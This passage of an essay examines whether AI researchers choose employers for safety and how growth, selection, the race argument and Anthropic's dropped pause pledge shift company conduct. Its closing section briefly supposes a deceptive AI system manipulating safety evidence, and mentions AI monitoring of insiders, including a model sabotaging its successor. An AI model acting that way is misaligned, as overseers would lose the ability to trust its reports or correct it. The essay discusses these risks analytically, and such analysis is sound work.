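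Researchers also follow colleagues to new companies. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. If one scientist moves because of safety and five friends follow, the data will contain six moves to a company with a reputation for caution, even though only one person moved because of safety.

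Leike, whose team at OpenAI was short of computing power, could have moved to Anthropic to get more of it or to work for a more careful employer. These motives are hard to separate, because giving safety researchers enough computing power is one way for a company to be careful.

### What researchers say

The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan said people had left because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, with a six-month wait for some papers. Nolan did not report anyone saying that people left because they thought another company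 was safer.

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's appeal to the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working, the lack of pressure to become a manager and the popularity of Claude among programmers. It doesn't mention safety. Its explanation is an informed guess, because SignalFire analysed career histories and didn't survey the people who moved.

Five interviews and a guess are too little evidence to show that safety is unimportant to researchers. Several people left DeepMind over its military work. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists responsible leadership among the things top researchers consider, along with money, computing power and a company's chance of leading the field, but it doesn't say how much weight they give to each.

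Anthropic's leaders say the mission matters most. Amodei said in 2025 that rivals offering huge salaries were "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Mann said that employees who turned down Meta thought they could only make money there, while their "best case" at Anthropic was to "affect the future of humanity".

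Refusing a higher offer is better evidence than praising the mission in an interview. But executives have an interest in telling such stories, and these employees would also have given up unvested shares in a fast-growing company by leaving. Saying they want to affect the future of humanity also doesn't show that they want to be careful, since an ambitious researcher with no worries about AI could say the same thing.

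Joe Carlsmith was franker about his mixed motives when he joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepts that equity could bias his decisions but decides to take it for now. He mentions the money he could give away, as well as his own security, his family and the freedom to choose later jobs. He also writes that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He clearly cares about safety, but his choice doesn't show how much pay he would have given up for it.

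Existing surveys don't show whether researchers move to companies they think safer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook, now called Meta. About a fifth of the people who recently left DeepMind went to Meta. They may not have been among the researchers surveyed, but Meta can evidently still hire from a field where trust in it was low.

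AIWI has invited staff at six frontier AI companies to take an anonymous survey about risk and has promised not to compare their employers. The promise should help people answer honestly, but it also means the survey won't show whether worried researchers are moving between companies. A survey could test this better by asking people who had two job offers what each paid and which they took. Zeki or SignalFire could also publish separate figures for safety researchers. If people are moving because of safety concerns, the flow towards Anthropic should be much more one-sided among these researchers than among other engineers.

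### Reputation and conduct

Even researchers who care a great deal about safety have to choose an employer based on what they can see from outside. An applicant can read a company's safety policy, listen to its chief executive and notice which well-known researchers work there, but she can't see whether managers shortened last month's tests or what happened to anyone who objected.

A reputation for safety attracts researchers less when they doubt it is deserved. Take the researcher who would give up $400,000 a year to work at the more careful company. If she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the company deserves its reputation, she would give up only $200,000. Its $900,000 offer is then worth $1.1 million to her, so she takes the rival's $1.2 million. Even if the company really is careful, it loses her because it can't prove that it is.

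A careless company with a good reputation saves as much on salaries as a careful one would, at least until its employees find out it is careless and tell people. For example, OpenAI could recruit for its Superalignment team by promising the team computing power, and applicants had no way to check how much the team would receive.

Insiders can be misled too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a critic who heard more than a dozen times from Anthropic employees that the company's safety policy "binds them to a mast", meaning that, like Ulysses, the company would be unable to give in to temptation. Anthropic has since dropped the policy's pledge to halt development. If employees misjudged how binding the policy was, applicants were unlikely to judge it correctly.

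Applicants learn more about a company from decisions that hurt its business. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and it restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Meyer argues in *Mission as Management* that people who care about such questions learned from the Pentagon dispute where to apply, and mentions a senior OpenAI researcher who announced a move to Anthropic.

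But Mills points out these decisions may not have reduced Anthropic's revenue overall. After the dispute, its Claude app reached first place in the American app charts. A refusal that brings in customers may be sincere, but an applicant can't learn from it what the company will do when caution clearly loses money.

Anthropic tests its applicants more thoroughly than they can test the company. According to The Information, its behavioural interview counts for more than those at other AI companies and includes more questions about ethics. One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote online that they had said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Now that the question is public, candidates can prepare a better answer, and some already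 pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

People who already work in the industry are better informed than most applicants because they have friends at several companies, but even they may have to take a job to find out how safe a company is. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving quickly. He reached that view after four months at the company, and he gave up his equity to leave.

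Few people will give up that much to learn how a company behaves, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell the next applicant. The outside evaluators whom Amodei has promised to admit could make it much easier to find out if they publish their findings. Until then, an applicant can at least ask the interviewer when the company last delayed a release for safety reasons, and what it lost by doing so.

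## How growth, selection and the race argument change a company

A researcher who chose an employer for its caution may find three years later that the company has changed. Mission drift is a gradual change in a company's conduct away from its founding purpose. Worried employees can lose influence this way even if no one refutes their concerns. New hires may outnumber them, or the most worried may leave. Those who stay may come to see building AI as the responsible choice, and AI may take over the work that made them hard to replace.

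### Growth

Nolan reported a Zeki figure that Anthropic's research and engineering staff was growing by 152 percent a year. If that rate continues, a staff of 100 would grow to 252 after one year and 635 after two. If none of the original 100 left, they would make up 16 percent of the staff after two years. If a fifth of them left, the rest would make up 13 percent.

The table applies the same calculation to Zeki's growth rates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The last column shows how recently half the staff would have joined if growth were steady and nobody left.

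| Company | Yearly growth | 100 people become, after two years | Original staff's share, at most | Half the staff arrived within the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 635 | 16% | 9 months |
| OpenAI | 97% | 388 | 26% | 12 months |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 161 | 62% | 35 months |

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that employees across Anthropic have worked there for a median of about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

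Newcomers can care about safety as much as anyone, but they don't know what the company used to do. Someone who joined in the spring can't tell that a safety review used to take three weeks and now takes one. Newcomers also have most of their equity still to earn.

Growth can make objectors more numerous and less influential at the same time. Suppose 60 of the original 100 people would object if the company broke a safety promise, but only a fifth of new hires would. After two years there are 167 objectors, almost three times as many as before, but they have gone from a majority to about a quarter of the staff and would lose a vote they once would have won. If they do work the company needs, though, they could do more damage than before by leaving together.

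For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Five people can't represent a workforce of more than 5,000, and former employees may be more disappointed than those who stayed. But the company seems to have grown more than its executives intended. A press profile from the summer, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, reported that they didn't plan to add many people to the roughly 3,000 they had. By the November listing, there were about 5,300.

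Anthropic tries to counter this through hiring. Mills reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, and has to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. The company also refuses to negotiate pay, which may put off people who mainly want the highest offer. Two former employees said the interview didn't always include the question about Anthropic's shares becoming worthless, so the company may have added it in response to the problem.

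Amodei also tries to keep the staff united by talking to them frankly. He said on a podcast that he is "unfiltered" with employees and avoids "corpo speak", according to Fortune (2026). That probably helps 5,000 people share a purpose. It also means that most of them learn from the chief executive what that purpose requires, and employees can't restrain him unless some are willing to disagree with him about it.

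Seniority is the best reason to doubt that growth has weakened the influence of Anthropic's worried staff. People who joined early often run teams, so 16 percent of the staff may make far more than 16 percent of the decisions. Samuel Marks, who leads one of those teams, said the more senior employees are more concerned.

OpenAI has disbanded a team meant to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. It created the mission alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024. TechCrunch, as quoted on Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating the mission to the public and to OpenAI's own employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role he said would also serve the mission (Panda, 2026,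 *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*), but he had left by August.

The team's seven members couldn't have restrained OpenAI, and they had no known power to delay a release, so losing the team matters much less than losing the Superalignment team in 2024. But a company that nearly doubles its research staff every year has many new employees who need to learn its mission, and OpenAI didn't make anyone in particular responsible for teaching them.

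### Selection

The average opinion in a company can change even if the company doesn't grow and nobody in it changes their mind. For example, ten researchers might each estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Two say 40 percent, three say 10 percent and five say 2 percent, so the average is 12 percent. The two most worried resign. Other people who would say 40 percent don't apply to replace them, and the company hires one person who says 10 percent and one who says 2 percent. The average is now 5.2 percent.

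Although the only change was that two people left, an executive could truthfully announce that the researchers' estimate of the danger had more than halved. It would sound as if the researchers had learned something reassuring.

OpenAI has lost enough senior safety staff to make this plausible there. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021, and the leaders of the Superalignment team left in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more recent departures, including Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios doesn't say that any of them left in protest, and their successors may be just as worried. OpenAI was also losing executives who didn't work on safety.

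Anthropic attracts and keeps people who are worried about AI, not only optimists. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith both fear that AI could destroy humanity. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, and Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining to help design the character of its Claude models.

But a company can select for a different belief. Imagine ten researchers who all put the danger at 20 percent. Five think a careful company should build the technology before a careless one does, and the other five think nobody should build it. If only the first five apply to Anthropic, its staff will be just as worried as the field they came from, but none of them will want the company to stop while its rivals carry on.

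Some people in the second group now see Anthropic as an opponent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters against AI that improves itself. Anthropic's managers will rarely meet people with these views among their own staff.

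Very few people move from one group to the other, or at least few have talked about it. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and resigned in the late summer of 2026. In a public letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh wrote that few people leave the company, so few have seen it from outside. Low turnover looks like good news for a careful company, but it can also mean that employees seldom hear from anyone who used to agree with them and stopped.

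### Worry as a reason to build

The race argument can turn fear of AI into support for building it faster. Suppose Anthropic's staff think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster if their company leads and a 20 percent chance if a rival does. By their estimates, leading lowers the danger by 10 percentage points. Then a series of alarming tests leads them to double both estimates, to 20 and 40 percent. Leading now lowers the danger by 20 points, so they have twice as strong a reason to stay ahead.

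If those numbers were right and nothing else changed, this reasoning would hold, and a company that dropped out would make the world more dangerous. But the company's own racing may affect the numbers. Under the original estimates, if Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the average danger is 15 percent. If its dropping out made rivals feel less hurried and they got the danger down to 14 percent, then staying in the race would be slightly worse. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and people whose salaries and friends are at Anthropic may find it easier to believe that dropping out would increase the danger.

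By Zarkesh's account, the race argument expanded at Anthropic while he watched. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he believes Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he was disturbed by how good a reason people seemed to need before they would risk falling behind.

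Zarkesh also describes an effect on how staff judged other companies. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, when OpenAI published data about its training, people at Anthropic found it easier to see this as a competitive move than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI were sincere, they would have to ask whether they still needed to beat it. Zarkesh says he realised only after leaving how far this had shaped his own judgment.

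In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) accepts that it may be hard to know what someone should do if they expect others to build the technology anyway, but he argues that such a person has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, the race argument might justify building a model, but not treating the race as something that can't be changed. Amodei's calls for an agreed slowdown partly meet that standard, but Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders still don't act as their stated beliefs require.

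### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest example of the race argument at work, because the company wrote down its reasons. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of increasingly strict safeguards tied to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft.

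The company also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors.

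| If safeguards aren't ready and... | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| a careless rival is close | Pause | No promise to delay |

The promises in the last column cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". For now, that means a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

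The bottom row matters most. A careful company needs a binding promise when a rival is close, because it will be most tempted to cut corners then. Anthropic's managers also decide whether a rival counts as close and careless, and they will often have to guess.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's central reason is the race argument. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

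In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It couldn't tell clearly from its tests when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to put in place alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against foreign spies "currently not possible".

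The company could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it rejected this option as a betrayal of the policy's intent. That deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to notice.

Anthropic also claimed that the old policy had worked in some respects. Having to comply with it had pushed the company to build better filters against requests about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But if rivals followed Anthropic in making a promise, they may also follow it in withdrawing one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

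#### What the staff lost and gained

Employees had no formal part in the decision. Under the new policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Staff did gain information, because Anthropic promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and said ordinary staff would see the unredacted version. It also promised to protect people who report breaches of the policy and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

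Staff can read more about the danger than before, but they have lost a rule they could point to. Under the old policy, an engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could remind managers that the company had promised to pause. Now a manager can answer that a rival is three months behind. Going ahead for that reason doesn't breach the new policy, so the engineer has no violation to report.

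Employees do not seem to have protested publicly. Mrinank Sharma had resigned two weeks earlier without mentioning the policy, and no employee is known to have left at the time because of it. Some staff had told a critic that the old policy bound the company to a mast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when Anthropic dropped the pledge, a board member used the same image to explain why the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". After leaving, Zarkesh cited the change as an example of competition eroding safety limits.

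Employees may have stayed quiet because they had complained in private or agreed with the company's reasons. The growth figures suggest another explanation. If the median employee in November had been there for nine months, about half of the staff had joined since the company dropped the pledge. They had never worked under it, so they hadn't lost anything.

#### Was it drift?

Amodei defended the change in October, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces their argument. Calvin had listed nine reasons he doubted the company, including the new policy. Amodei replied that the policy needed flexibility, and he listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict limits on biological questions, the delay of its Mythos model and the dispute with the Pentagon. He said his strategy had always been a "race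 to the top", in which one company shows that careful development is possible and others have to follow. He said this works far better if that company is at the frontier.

Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Anthropic also chose to delay pretraining by six weeks in November, though no pledge required it. That supports Amodei, because a company that had stopped caring about safety would not have chosen the delay.

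Anthropic's caution about each model now depends on its leaders' judgment, so employees who want the company to pause have to persuade them again every time. This is a better criticism than the charge that Anthropic no longer means what it says, which looks too strong. The company amended the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its own version history.

### "Not a safe AI company"

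The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.

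About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon presumably doesn't object to racing, so the signatures don't show a shared demand for caution. The signers do share a distrust of a company that, in the words of the organiser Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

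The word "quietly" is unfair, at least for the pause, because Anthropic announced that change, explained it at length and listed it in a public record of revisions. The contradiction over self-improving AI is harder to answer. Anthropic warns that such systems could escape control, but the Center for AI Safety points out that the company also presents them to investors as an advantage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

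The statement could strengthen or weaken employee pressure. If a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire, damage to that reputation gives managers a reason to repair it. But the people who worry most about AI are also the most likely to believe the statement. If they stop applying, the company loses the recruits who might have pushed it towards caution, as in the example of the ten researchers.

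### Automation

Growth, selection and the race argument each change who works at a company or what its employees want. Automation could make employees' demands matter less, because a company doesn't have to give in to people it doesn't need.

AI already does a good part of the research. One item on Calvin's list was that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The figure is hard to interpret, since leading a task isn't the same as doing it alone and some tasks matter much more than others. Amodei didn't dispute the figure and described it as ordinary business.

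Automation hasn't reduced hiring so far. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23 percent a year since 2022, and much faster at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two are among the companies that use AI most heavily in their own research. They may be hiring for a short period in which people and AI work well together, but the figures as of 2026 give no sign that they have stopped needing staff.

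The experts who remain could even become more valuable for a while. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of human work. A researcher who walks out for one day delays it by 1 percent. If AI can do 90 of those days' work almost instantly, the project takes about ten days, and the same walkout delays it by 10 percent. It is also easier to organise ten people than a hundred.

Companies act as if this were true. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, rejoined OpenAI in the summer to work on AI that improves AI, according to a report cited by Axios. OpenAI needed a human expert for this work because such experts are still scarce, although this is the project most likely to change that.

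But this leverage won't last if AI keeps improving. Once AI can also do the last ten days of work, no researcher's absence will delay anything. A company that needs only ten researchers can also choose them carefully, and its managers would have strong reason not to keep the ones most likely to walk out. Garrison Lovely's advice to use the leverage soon makes sense if AI develops this way, although nobody knows how long the leverage will last.

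Employees could lose their power to warn as well as their power to withhold work. In its February policy, Anthropic acknowledged that AI might eventually do much of the analysis behind its own safety assessments, and that a deceptive system might then manipulate the evidence. Safety would depend heavily on people who can check that evidence independently, but revenue wouldn't necessarily depend on them, so the company could lose them without delaying a release.

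The same policy contains a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the records for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This is a sensible precaution against theft and against a model that sabotages its successor, but it would also make it much easier to find an engineer who had copied a worrying test result to show a journalist.
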